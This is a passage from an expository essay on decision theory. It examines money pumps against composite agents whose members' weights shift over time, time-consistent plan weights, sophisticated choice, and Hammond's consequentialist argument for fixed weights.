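Constantine loses nearly all influence in ten days. Millner and Heal defend this kind of change as fair with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner with plan weights leaves things as they are, because Ada's small weight at seventy reflects the good time she has already had. A time-invariant planner looks only at the future, treats the sisters' claims as equal, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most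 people to find that unfair to Bertha.

It is less certain that weights adjust for past consumption when a group's membership changes. If a country finds oil, each generation of voters will decide how much to extract, and there is no reason to expect them to adjust their weights for what earlier voters consumed. Time invariance may then be the more realistic description. But it is no safer, because a country that renews equal weights in every generation has the couple's problem on a larger scale.

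The distinction also affects how to interpret the laboratory results. Jackson and Yariv's planners made each choice once and never revisited it after time had passed. Millner and Heal object that this tests only stationarity, which even a planner with plan weights would violate. A proper test would let the group receive the first part of the chosen stream and then ask the planner to choose again. The experiment shows that people take differences in patience into account, but not how many of those people a bookie could have exploited. A 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues is more direct evidence. As Millner and Heal read it, the data clearly rule out households with a single discount factor and fixed weights, but often fit households whose weights change in the way the formula requires.

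The 2026 paper on dividends cites Millner and Heal alongside Jackson and Yariv for the claim that such composites are generally time-inconsistent, although Millner and Heal mainly argue that the right weight schedule prevents this inconsistency.

### Work and play

Pitis reaches the same rule in a different way, starting from an example about procrastination. A person has two motives, work and play, and spends each day on one or the other. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play motive, whose discount factor is also 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work motive, whose discount factor is 0.9. Each motive has a weight of 1.

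| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work for ever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day, so the person plays today, intending to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same plans have the same values, so the person plays again. They never work and end up with the worst plan in the table.

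This outcome isn't Pareto-dominated. The play motive gets 1.00 from it, the most it could get, so any other plan would be worse for that motive. The problem appears only in the composite's own scores, where on every day the person would rather have worked for ever from then on than played for ever.

A bookie could add a loss that is bad for both motives. Each day, the person values work tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and play tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they would pay a little to sign up for a working day. The next morning, they value play at 0.5 and work at only 0.3, so they would pay again to get out of it. They then spend the day playing, which they could have done without paying the bookie.

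Pitis proves that no fixed weights can solve this in general. The theorem asks for a composite that obeys expected utility theory, is time-consistent, is indifferent whenever all its members are, ignores none of them, and can cope with any members who are themselves consistent. No such composite exists. In outline, the first three requirements together imply that each member's weight times the member's discount factor equals the same weight times the composite's discount factor, δ. For two members,

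w₁δ₁ = w₁δ and w₂δ₂ = w₂δ.

If neither weight is zero, both members must have the discount factor δ, which contradicts the assumption that they can differ.

The way out is to let the weights on the right-hand side be new ones, w₁′ and w₂′. Dividing one equation by the other then gives

w₁′/w₂′ = (w₁δ₁)/(w₂δ₂),

so the composite should multiply each weight by that member's discount factor after every step. After one day the play motive has a weight of 0.5 and the work motive 0.9. Play now scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person gets to work. A day later the scores are 0.125 and 0.243, and the gap between them keeps growing in relative terms. The person plays once, works ever after, and gets the 3.20.

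Pitis's rule is more general than Millner and Heal's because it allows a member's discount factor to depend on the situation and on what the composite does. The plan weights then depend on what has happened so far as well as on the date, so the composite needs memory to apply them, though Pitis shows that one extra number per member is enough. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that acts for Alice and Bob, who receive the same rewards but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent must decide how many steps to wait before making a move, and it cannot decide optimally without memory. If the two start with equal weights, Alice's plan weight doubles relative to Bob's at every step, so the agent must know how many steps have passed.

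However, Pitis doesn't think a composite should follow its plan weights forever. Doing so would let the first day's weights determine decisions on every later day, which is hard to justify if the days represent generations. Pitis therefore proposes compromises that let the influence of the early weights lapse or fade.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Weights can also change for reasons other than discount factors. In a case that Critch and Russell describe, they should respond to news. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

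If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person gets 20. But the robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. This amounts to a bet on the cake's colour, and each expects to gain from it given their own beliefs.

A robot with fixed weights can't keep to this agreement. Suppose it gives each of them a weight of 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red. Giving it all to Alice scores 0.5 × 30 = 15, while cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot cuts it in half. Other fixed weights don't help. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it if her weight is above 2/3, Bob gets all of it if her weight is below 1/3, and they share it if her weight is in between. Critch and Russell prove that with any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

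The robot with fixed weights is also easy to pump. Suppose the default is to cut the cake in half. Before anyone has seen the cake, a bookie offers to replace the split with the bet, for a fee of three units each from Alice and Bob. The robot scores the bet at 27 and the split at 20, so it pays. Once the colour is known, it scores the split at 20 and the result of the bet at 15, so it pays the same fee again to go back. Alice and Bob each end up with half the cake minus six units. The bookie makes this profit whether the cake is red or green, and doesn't need to know the colour in advance.

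To avoid this, the robot has to change its weights. Under Critch and Russell's main theorem, the robot should multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave to what the robot has since observed. It should also use each member's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that member. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot honours the bet.

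This works because the robot behaves like a single agent with a single problem. In that problem, a coin weighted by the members' starting weights decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. The robot doesn't see how the coin lands. Critch and Russell prove that a policy isn't Pareto-dominated exactly when it is the best policy for some problem of this kind. The robot's later weights are its credences about how the coin landed, which it updates on evidence in the ordinary way. The best policy for a single problem stays the best as the problem unfolds, so the robot never has a reason to pay to undo an earlier decision.

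In the mixed problem a red cake has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Alice's weight will therefore be 0.9 with probability 0.5 and 0.1 with probability 0.5, and its expected value is 0.5, exactly what it is now. The same holds for any starting weights and any number of observations. If P(o) is the probability of an observation o in the mixed problem, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives it, then the expected later weight is

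Σ P(o) × wᵢPᵢ(o)/P(o) = wᵢ Σ Pᵢ(o) = wᵢ.

Here the weights are certain to change, but nobody can foresee the direction from the standpoint of the mixed problem, so a bookie has no predictable shift to exploit. Alice, however, expects her own weight to rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and Bob expects the same for his, which is why both are happy with the arrangement. A bookie who agrees with Alice might try to profit from the rise she expects, but would be gambling on the colour of the cake.

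### A test for exploitability

None of these papers gives a rule for every case, but their results can be combined into a test. The plan weights are found by multiplying each member's starting weight by the member's discount factor once for every step that has passed, and by the probability the member gave to whatever the composite has observed since the start, then scaling the results. A composite that takes each offer as it comes is open to a pump when its actual weights will differ enough from its plan weights to reverse its ranking of two options that a bookie can offer.

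In the running example, neither member discounts the future and both agree on the facts. The plan weights therefore stay at (0.7, 0.3), and the scheduled change to (0.3, 0.7) departs from them. This change is large enough to reverse the composite's preference between A and B. A change to only (0.6, 0.4) would not reverse it, so the bookie would need other goods. For example, if member 2 preferred B by 20 units instead of 10, the composite would prefer A by one unit at date 0 and B by two units at date 1, and the bookie could exploit the smaller change.

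Constantine's plan weight on day 1 is 0.385, and the couple stops waiting for the fifteen units if his actual weight is above 0.444. Equal weights are well above that threshold. If his weight were 0.42, the couple would turn down the bookie's second swap, but they would still change their minds if the bookie could offer 14.7 units instead of fifteen. Their preference in each direction would be worth less than a tenth of a unit, so the bookie could charge only very small fees.

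## Whether foresight protects the composite

The basic pump works on a composite that buys A without predicting what it will do next. The obvious remedy is to predict this before buying, an idea that goes back to Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz advised people who know they keep abandoning their plans to reject every plan they won't carry out and pick the best of the rest. He called this consistent planning.

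Strotz's formula for finding that plan used only the rate at which a person discounts the very next moment. Robert Pollak thought the formula was faulty, and in 1968 he proposed a procedure that works backwards from the last date. According to the economist Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Decision theorists now call this way of working backwards sophisticated choice.

For a composite, the procedure runs as follows. Go to the last choice points in the tree and mark the option that the composite will take at each, using the weights it will have then. Then go back one step. Each move now leads to a known outcome, so mark the move whose outcome scores highest under the weights of that earlier date. Continue until you reach the start. In symbols, let Wₜ be the composite's weighted sum at date t, and let o(n) be the outcome that it predicts from a choice point n. At the end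 of a branch, o(n) is simply the outcome there. At a choice point on date t,

o(n) = whichever o(m) has the highest Wₜ(o(m)),

where m ranges over the points that one move can reach. The composite thus uses its later weights to predict what it will do, but its present weights to judge whether it likes the result. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, add a rule for ties: if the later chooser is indifferent, the earlier one gets its way.

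In the basic pump, a sophisticated composite predicts that if it buys A, it will pay again at date 1 to get B back. At date 0, buying A therefore scores −3 and keeping B scores 3, so the composite declines the first trade and keeps B for free. It would prefer to buy A and keep it, but it knows it won't follow that plan.

### Paying to be left alone

Suppose the composite starts with A. The bookie announces at date 0 that B will be on sale at date 1 for A plus three euros. The bookie also offers to cancel that sale permanently if the composite pays six euros now.

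The tree has two choice points. At date 0 the composite can pay the six euros, which ends the tree, or refuse and go on to date 1. At date 1 it can buy B or keep A, and the tree ends either way.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | W at date 0 | W at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nothing paid | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| B, three euros poorer | −3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| A, six euros poorer | 4 | −6 | 1 | −3 |

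At date 1, the composite's weights will be (0.3, 0.7). Buying B will then score 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 7 = 4 and keeping A will score 3, so the composite will buy B. At date 0, its weights are (0.7, 0.3), so that purchase scores 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 7 = 0. Paying for the cancellation scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1, so the composite pays the six euros.

The composite ends up with A, the good it started with, and six euros less. It could have kept A for free by refusing twice, and both members would have been six units better off. On both dates, the composite ranks keeping A for free above what it got. Foresight caused this loss, because the composite paid only to prevent a choice that it correctly predicted it would otherwise make.

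A naive composite would have kept its six euros. At date 0, getting A for free scores highest, so it refuses to pay for a cancellation it thinks it doesn't need. At date 1, it buys B for three euros, which is only an ordinary purchase.

The most the bookie can get is just under eight euros, the same limit as in the basic pump. If B will cost p euros at date 1, the composite will buy it as long as p is below 4. At date 0, A is worth four units more than B, and buying B would also cost p euros, so cancelling the sale is worth 4 + p. The composite will therefore pay more to cancel as p rises, until the price is so high that it would turn B down anyway.

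In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of choice between menus, a sophisticated chooser can prefer a shorter menu to a longer one. A chooser who prefers "A only" to "A or B" but is indifferent between "A or B" and "B only" expects to pick B from the longer menu. The composite has these preferences at date 0. It values "A only" at 7 and "A, or B for three euros" at 0, the score of B for three euros alone. The bookie therefore charges it to remove the option of buying B.

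The composite can lose out without paying anyone. Suppose that B will be free at date 1, and that a well-wisher will give the composite three euros if it still has A after that. The composite can also settle for A at date 0, without the bonus. At date 1, A with the bonus would score 6 and B would score 7, so the composite would take B. Foreseeing this, it settles for A at date 0 and gives up three euros that both members wanted. Rabinowicz described a similar loss for cyclic preferences in 2001. He and Gustafsson later pointed out that forgoing a benefit in this way doesn't make an agent exploitable, since nobody profits.

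### Choice points that the composite never reaches

The composite pays six euros because of what it predicts it would do at date 1, but once it has paid, it never gets to make that choice. Philosophers have debated whether such a prediction is a good enough reason to pay in connection with cyclic preferences, where foresight long seemed to be a complete defence. Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" can stop trading. Wlodek Rabinowicz had argued along the same lines until he found a counterexample in the autumn of 1997, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000).

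This money pump relies on a persistent exploiter. In the example of the dean and the three contracts, the dean has three chances to make an offer and repeats any offer that you refuse. The dean first offers the assistant professorship in place of the full one, then the associate professorship in place of that, then the full professorship again for $20. If you refuse the first offer, you will accept it the second time and move on to the associate professorship at the last stage. If you accept the first offer, you will end up with the full professorship you started with, minus $20. You prefer that to the associate professorship, so you accept all three offers even though you foresee the outcome.

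This calculation depends on what you would do after refusing the first offer. But if it is right, refusing is irrational, and somebody who has just acted irrationally has some reason to doubt that they will act rationally afterward. Their doubt may even be correct, since irrationality could become a habit. If you thought that accepting the first offer would leave you with the assistant professorship, you could sensibly refuse it.

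*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. You have the full professorship, and the dean first asks you for $20 in return for nothing. If you refuse, he offers the associate professorship. If you refuse that too, he offers the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the meeting. At the last offer you would take the assistant professorship, because you prefer it to the full one. At the second you would therefore take the associate professorship, because you prefer it to the assistant one. So at the first offer you are choosing between the associate professorship and the full one minus $20, and you pay the $20 because you prefer the
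 latter.

At every point in this tree, the move that backward induction recommends ends the game. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that, to justify backward induction, it is then enough to assume that you stay rational, and trust yourself to stay rational, at points you can reach by acting rationally, so they need no assumption about what happens after a mistake.

The composite's tree has the same feature, because paying ends it at date 0 and buying B ends it at date 1. Suppose refusing to pay the six euros were rational. Then the composite could reach date 1 by acting rationally, so it would choose rationally there and buy B, and it could count on this at date 0. But that makes refusing worth 0 and paying worth 1, so refusing is not rational. Nothing forces us to conclude that paying is also irrational, which would leave the composite with no rational move. The composite can consistently expect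 to buy B at date 1, and that expectation gives it a clear reason to pay.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that preferences stay fixed, so the professor can predict the choice at the last offer from current preferences, but the composite has to predict a choice it would make with weights it doesn't yet have. The argument therefore needs the weight schedule as an extra premise, and somebody could accept everything Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume about rationality and still doubt the schedule.

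Exploiting a composite whose weights change takes a simpler decision tree than exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences. A preference cycle needs at least three goods, and the pump against it has three offers. The composite is vulnerable with only two goods and two choices.

The possible losses also differ. If you will always give up one more cent to move to the contract you like better, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until you pay a million dollars at the very first offer. The composite in the running example changes its preference only once, so it can never lose eight euros. The couple who take turns having the bigger say are closer to the professor. Suppose they have A in January, when the weights favour member 1, and a bookie will make one offer a month until they accept one:

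- In December they would pay three euros for B, since otherwise they keep A.
- In November, when they prefer A, they would pay six euros to keep it and end the series, since otherwise they get B for three.
- In October they would pay nine euros for B, since otherwise they keep A and pay six.

Each step back adds three euros, because each month's preference is worth four. In January they pay thirty-six euros to keep A and receive no further offers, losing on the first day what a naive couple lost over a whole year.

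### Losses that foresight does not touch

The basic pump fails if the composite looks ahead, and selling it protection fails if it doesn't, but some losses occur either way. One example is the earlier composite that chose between (4, 0) and (0, 8) at date 0, then between (8, 0) and (0, 4) at date 1, and ended with (4, 4) when it could have had (8, 8). With perfect foresight, it knows at date 0 that it will choose (0, 4) at date 1 whatever it does now, so it is choosing between totals of (4, 4) and (0, 12). With weights of (0.7, 0.3), these score 4 and 3.6, so it still picks (4, 4).

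The philosopher Tom Dougherty designed a pump of this type for cyclic preferences. You start with one unit each of three goods and can make three trades, each of which you would welcome whatever you do about the other two, so the pump doesn't need backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have two reservations about it. It assumes that your liking for another unit of a good doesn't depend on how many you have, and that your choice now won't affect how rational you will be later. The first reservation also applies to the pump against the composite, which requires the members' utilities to add up across the two dates. The second has less force there, because a composite that doubted its later rationality would need a particular reason to expect that choosing (0, 8) now would make it choose (8, 0) later.

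Losses like this may be common. In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2021) study a child who correctly predicts how its preferences will change. They prove that, except in special cases, some parental intervention is a Pareto improvement on the path the child would choose by backward induction. If the child misjudges its future preferences, there may be no such intervention. So even with correct foresight and no bookie involved, the child can choose a path that could be improved for everyone concerned.

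Selden and Wei have worked out the conditions under which looking ahead makes no difference to a plan for spending money. Suppose a composite has €120 to divide among three members, and pays one at each of dates 0, 1 and 2. Each member's utility is the logarithm of the money they receive, so each extra euro matters less than the last. At date 0, all three have equal weight. At date 1, when the first member has already been paid, the second has three times the weight of the third.

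A naive composite plans to give €40 to each. It pays the first member €40, but then divides the remaining €80 in proportion to its new weights, giving €60 to the second and €20 to the third. A sophisticated composite knows that whatever it leaves will be split three to one. If it pays the first member c, it expects a total utility of

ln c + ln(0.75(120 − c)) + ln(0.25(120 − c)) = ln c + 2 ln(120 − c) + a constant.

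The unequal split affects only the constant, so the best c is still 40. The composite foresees the change and pays out the same amounts.

Pollak had already noticed that naive and sophisticated plans agree when utility is logarithmic. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find two wider classes of preferences for which they agree at all prices and budgets. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for consumption in three periods. In the first class, the rankings in periods one and two have the forms

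U⁽¹⁾ = f⁽¹⁾(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U⁽²⁾ = f⁽²⁾(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃).

The function g has to be the same in both, but f can change. With preferences like these, the best amount to spend in period one doesn't depend on later prices, and a change in how you divide the rest doesn't affect it either. In the second class,

U⁽¹⁾ = f(c₁) + g⁽¹⁾(c₂) + c₃ and U⁽²⁾ = g⁽²⁾(c₂) + c₃.

Here, an extra unit in period three is always worth the same, so you can decide how much to spend in period one by weighing it against period three alone. Selden and Wei leave open whether these two classes cover every case.

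In other cases, foresight usually changes the plan. If each member's utility is the square root of the money received, the naive composite pays out €40, €72 and €8. The sophisticated composite foresees that most of the money saved for the third member will go to the second, so it pays the first about €46 and leaves about €74 for the other two. Strotz imagined a similar case in a family of brothers. The eldest divides the yearly income from an estate, and everyone knows the order in which the brothers will die and pass on control. Strotz suggested that the current head might give his favourites even more because he knows they will be out of favour later.

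When naive and sophisticated plans agree in one of Selden and Wei's classes, the agent spends as if its preferences never changed. The composite with logarithmic utilities, for example, spends what a composite with fixed weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 would. Selden and Wei call such plans effectively consistent. They point out that these agents are still vulnerable to carefully chosen trades, but are safe in a competitive market where everyone knows present and future prices and the prices stay fixed. At fixed prices, a composite that paid three euros to swap B for A would get three euros back when it swapped A for B.

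Fixed prices are not always enough to protect the composite. Selden and Wei describe an example by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv in which a consumer's enjoyment in one period depends on what she consumed in another. She has perfect foresight and faces fixed prices, but she leaves part of her wealth unused. Her reason can only be to influence what she will choose later, so she resembles the composite that pays six euros to be left alone.

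### Uncertain weights, partial awareness and empty threats

Now suppose the composite is uncertain about its schedule. Its weights will move to (0.3, 0.7) with probability q and otherwise stay at (0.7, 0.3). If they stay put, it will turn down the offer of B and keep A for free. Refusing to pay for protection is therefore worth 0 × q + 7 × (1 − q) at date 0, and the composite will pay any fee below 7q. It will pay €6 only if q is above about 0.86. But even at q = 0.5 it will pay up to €3.50, and the bookie keeps the money whichever way the weights go.

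Uncertainty about whether the weights will move also weakens foresight as a defence against the basic pump. A composite that starts with B and buys A for three euros scores 4 if its weights stay put and −3 if they move. If q is the probability that they move, its expected score is 4 − 7q, which beats the 3 it gets from keeping B when q is below 1/7. In that case the composite buys A, and it pays for both swaps if the weights then move. Like the choice made by Doody's game-show contestant, this is a gamble that might have worked out, so it is weaker evidence of a fault than a certain loss would be.

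A composite may also know that its weights will change but underestimate by how much. Suppose it expects weights of (0.4, 0.6) at date 1 but will actually have (0.3, 0.7). It expects to score A at 4 and B at 6, so it thinks it would refuse to pay three euros for B. It therefore won't pay to cancel that offer, and if it starts with B, the basic pump will work on it.

The bookie can still sell the composite protection by making the later offer more attractive. If B will cost only one euro, the composite expects to buy it, since 6 − 1 is more than 4. That outcome scores 2 at date 0, so the composite will pay anything under five euros to prevent it. Partial awareness can thus leave a composite open to both pumps, though they don't count equally against it. In the basic pump, the bookie can be sure of the second sale only by knowing the schedule better than the composite does, so Gustafsson would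 not count that pump against the composite. Selling protection requires no such advantage, because the composite correctly expects that it would buy B for one euro.

Experience may not cure partial awareness. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models a person who stubbornly underestimates their own present bias and explains the resulting behaviour in other ways. In many stable situations, this person comes to predict their behaviour well but still acts in a more present-biased way than a sophisticated person would. A good record of predictions therefore doesn't establish that a composite understands its own weights. The amount it will pay to restrict its later choices may be more informative. *Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) bases a measure of naivety on commitment choices, since naive people overlook some commitments that would have benefited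 them, while sophisticated people choose the right ones.

The bookie's threat to sell B at date 1 works only if the composite believes it. If the bookie would lose by trading B for A and three euros, a composite that looks ahead can work out that the offer will never come, so it refuses to pay and keeps A. The threat is credible if the bookie can supply B at a profit or has signed a contract to sell it.

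The promise to cancel the sale must also be credible. Suppose the composite pays six euros and the bookie offers B for three euros anyway. At date 1, A with six euros less scores −3 and B with nine euros less scores −2, so the composite would buy. At date 0, B with nine euros less scores −6, which is worse than the 0 it gets by refusing to pay. A composite that distrusts the bookie will therefore keep its six euros at date 0 and buy B at date 1. It also has little reason to pay if a second bookie could make the same offer. This pump therefore needs an exploiter who can be relied on to stay away, unlike Rabinowicz's first pump, which needed one who would keep coming back.

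## Hammond's argument that choice should not depend on the shape of the decision tree

The economist Peter Hammond first wrote about agents whose preferences change in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). Its main example is a potential addict, who wants to try something once but will not want to stop after trying it. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), Hammond retells the example with sailors from the *Odyssey*.

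The short way home passes the Sirens' island. A sailor out at sea would most like to take it and get home early. Going round and arriving late is second best, and dying on the island is worst. But no sailor who has heard the Sirens has ever had the willpower to leave. Naive sailors take the short route, expecting to sail on, and die. Sophisticated sailors know what the singing would do to them, so they go round.

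Neither sailor gets home early, though any sailor who could settle the whole voyage with one choice at sea would choose to get home early. The possible outcomes are the same in each case, but the result depends on how the choices are arranged. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond argued that a rational agent's results should never depend on that arrangement.

### The premises

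In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) restates the argument and extends it to decisions that affect several people. He objects to the usual practice of treating an agent as if it chose one complete plan at the start, because in real decisions the agent can change its mind later. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may revise its plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened, and Hammond compares this to the inconsistency that Strotz studied.

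The argument therefore starts from behaviour in decision trees. A rule for behaviour lists the acceptable moves at every choice point. It can list several, but it must list at least one. The trees may also contain chance points, where something like a coin toss with known odds settles which branch comes next. Hammond places three requirements on the rule:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every logically possible finite tree with the outcomes in question, however artificial. Otherwise it might offer no guidance on a problem that could come up.
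- **Consistency.** Cut a tree at any choice point and keep only what lies ahead. The acceptable moves in this smaller tree must be the same as they were when it was part of the larger one.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same outcomes available, or the same lotteries over outcomes, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same results in both.

Write F(T) for the set of lotteries that the agent could reach in tree T by some series of moves, and Φ(T) for the set it could reach by acceptable moves. Consequentialism then requires that

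if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

The acceptable results Φ(T) of a tree T therefore depend only on the set F(T) of results available in it, not on the tree's shape, so a single function C gives Φ(T) = C(F(T)) for every tree.

In ethics, "consequentialism" usually means that results alone make acts right or wrong. Hammond's premise leaves open which results are good. He calls consistency "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a choice point faces only what lies ahead of it.

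### From behaviour to a ranking

None of these premises refers to preferences, but together they imply that the agent behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes. The proof requires only a tree with two choice points.

An agent faces a decision tree with three outcomes, X, Y and Z. At the start, it can choose Z, which ends the tree, or go on to a second point, where it chooses between X and Y.

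1. Suppose X is acceptable out of all three. The agent can reach X only by picking it at the second point, so X must be an acceptable pick there. By consistency, X is also acceptable when the choice between X and Y is the whole problem.
2. Suppose that Y is acceptable out of X and Y as well. Going on to the second point is acceptable, because it leads to X, and picking Y there is acceptable too. So Y is acceptable out of all three.

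By consequentialism, these conclusions hold for every tree with the same three outcomes. By unrestricted domain, they also hold if the outcomes trade places.

Now say that the agent weakly prefers X to Y if X is acceptable out of the two. Any two outcomes are comparable, because the rule always lists at least one of them as acceptable. To prove transitivity, suppose the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. At least one of the three must be acceptable out of all three. By step 2, if Z is acceptable then so is Y, and if Y is acceptable then so is X. X is therefore acceptable in every case, and by step 1 the agent weakly prefers X to Z.

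It takes little for this ranking to be complete. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarises the 1988 paper, and in a comment on it Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the result shows only how we can represent an agent's behaviour. An agent that finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like an agent that finds them equally good. That is right for a single pair, but the premises do exclude some incomparability. Suppose an agent accepts either X or Y, and also accepts either X or Y plus a euro. If it prefers Y plus a euro to Y alone, its choices are not transitive.

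A tree that begins with a coin toss yields the independence condition. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between X and Y, and if it lands tails, the agent gets Z. Consistency requires the agent to choose after heads as if there had been no toss. In another tree, the agent chooses before the toss between "X if heads, Z if tails" and "Y if heads, Z if tails". Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so consequentialism requires the agent to end up with the same lottery in both. It therefore prefers the lottery containing X exactly when it prefers X to Y. The same reasoning works for any other odds.

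The three premises still allow some agents that don't maximise expected utility. For example, a composite could always serve member 1 first and consider member 2 only to break ties. Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth premise, continuity. If a move stays acceptable as the odds in a tree approach some limit, it must also be acceptable at the limit. The composite in the example violates this. It would choose a 50.1% chance of a prize for member 1 over a 50% chance of that prize plus ten units for member 2. It would do the same at 50.01% and 50.001%, but at exactly 50% it would switch to the option that includes the ten units. With continuity added, the agent must maximise the expected value of one utility function in every tree.

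### What the composite does in different trees

When the composite in the running example has a single free choice between A and B, it takes A if the choice comes at date 0 and B if it comes at date 1. The same two outcomes are available whichever date it is, so the composite violates consequentialism.

The composite that paid six euros to be left alone does so more dramatically. It had three possible outcomes, and each of them results from some arrangement of the choices:

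| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| One choice among all three at date 0 | A, nothing paid |
| One choice among all three at date 1 | B, three euros poorer |
| Pay or refuse at date 0, then buy or refuse at date 1 | A, six euros poorer |

The result in the bottom row also conflicts with step 1 of the proof. When three outcomes are available, the composite ends up with A but six euros poorer, an outcome it would never pick over A for free in a direct choice on either date.

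An agent can violate consequentialism without losing money. Only the bottom row is Pareto-dominated. A composite that would choose A at date 0 and B at date 1, but faces only one of these choices, loses nothing. Hammond's premises therefore require more than avoiding sure losses in the trees that an agent actually meets.

A sophisticated composite satisfies consistency, because at date 1 it follows its current weights whatever happened earlier. A resolute composite that planned at date 0 to have A might stick to A at date 1, and then the date of the choice would no longer matter. But if it faced the same choice at date 1 with no earlier plan, it would take B, so it would violate consistency instead.

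### Why the weights have to stay fixed

Hammond's premises give the composite a single utility function, but they do not show that it is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. To get the weighted sum, Hammond adds two assumptions. The first is that the composite considers only each member's own chances, not how the members' outcomes are correlated. The second is that when a decision affects only one member, the composite chooses as it would if acting for that member alone. From these Hammond derives the condition in Harsanyi's theorem, that the composite is indifferent whenever all its members are.

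Suppose that both members are indifferent between two lotteries, P and Q. Replacing member 1's chances in P with those in Q, while leaving member 2's alone, affects only member 1, who is indifferent, so the composite is indifferent too. Replacing member 2's chances in the same way then gives Q, and the composite is indifferent to this change as well. The composite is therefore indifferent between P and Q.

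Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the composite's W is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights must be positive, since the composite must prefer what a member prefers when no other member is affected. Because Hammond's premises cover all trees, the same W, and so the same ratio between the weights, must represent the composite's choices at every date, but the composite in the running example needs one ratio at date 0 and another at date 1.

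This requirement applies to weights on final outcomes. In Hammond's trees, the outcome at the end of a branch includes everything relevant that happened along the way. So for Constantine and Patience, the couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, an outcome is a whole stream of consumption, which we can score from day 0 with equal weights. Ten units on day 1 score 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, and fifteen units on day 2 score 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 6.675. The couple's plan weights on day 1 give the same ranking, because they are these equal weights adjusted for measuring each member's utility from day 1.

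If the couple instead return to equal weights each morning, they get fifteen units when they decide on day 0 and ten when they decide on day 1, so they violate consequentialism even though their weights look fixed. In the running example, neither member discounts the future, so no such adjustment can explain the change in weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7).

### Is the date part of the outcome?

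A defender of the composite could deny that the two trees offer the same outcomes. For the couple whose main earner retires in June, choosing A in March, when that partner has the bigger say, might be a different outcome from choosing A in the summer.

Bernard Williams and Amartya Sen both observed that the notion of a consequence can be widened to include everything relevant to judging an act, such as whether it violates someone's rights. Hammond agrees, and admits that consequentialism is a tautology if nothing limits what counts as a consequence. He would rather people argued about what should count.

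Harsanyi's condition largely settles that argument for the composite. Each member gives A the same score no matter when the composite chooses it. Both members are therefore indifferent between "A, chosen at date 0" and "A, chosen at date 1", and the condition requires the composite to be indifferent too. The same is true of B. A transitive ranking then can't put A above B with one date attached and B above A with the other. Adding the date to the outcomes makes no difference unless some member cares about it.

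A member might care when the composite makes its choice. Suppose member 2 would resent the composite choosing A at date 1, and this resentment would lower member 2's utility by 15 units. With the weights fixed at (0.7, 0.3), choosing A at date 1 would score 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, while B would still score 3. This composite would choose A at date 0 and B at date 1 without violating any of Hammond's premises. The difference comes from member 2's utility function, not from a change in the weights.

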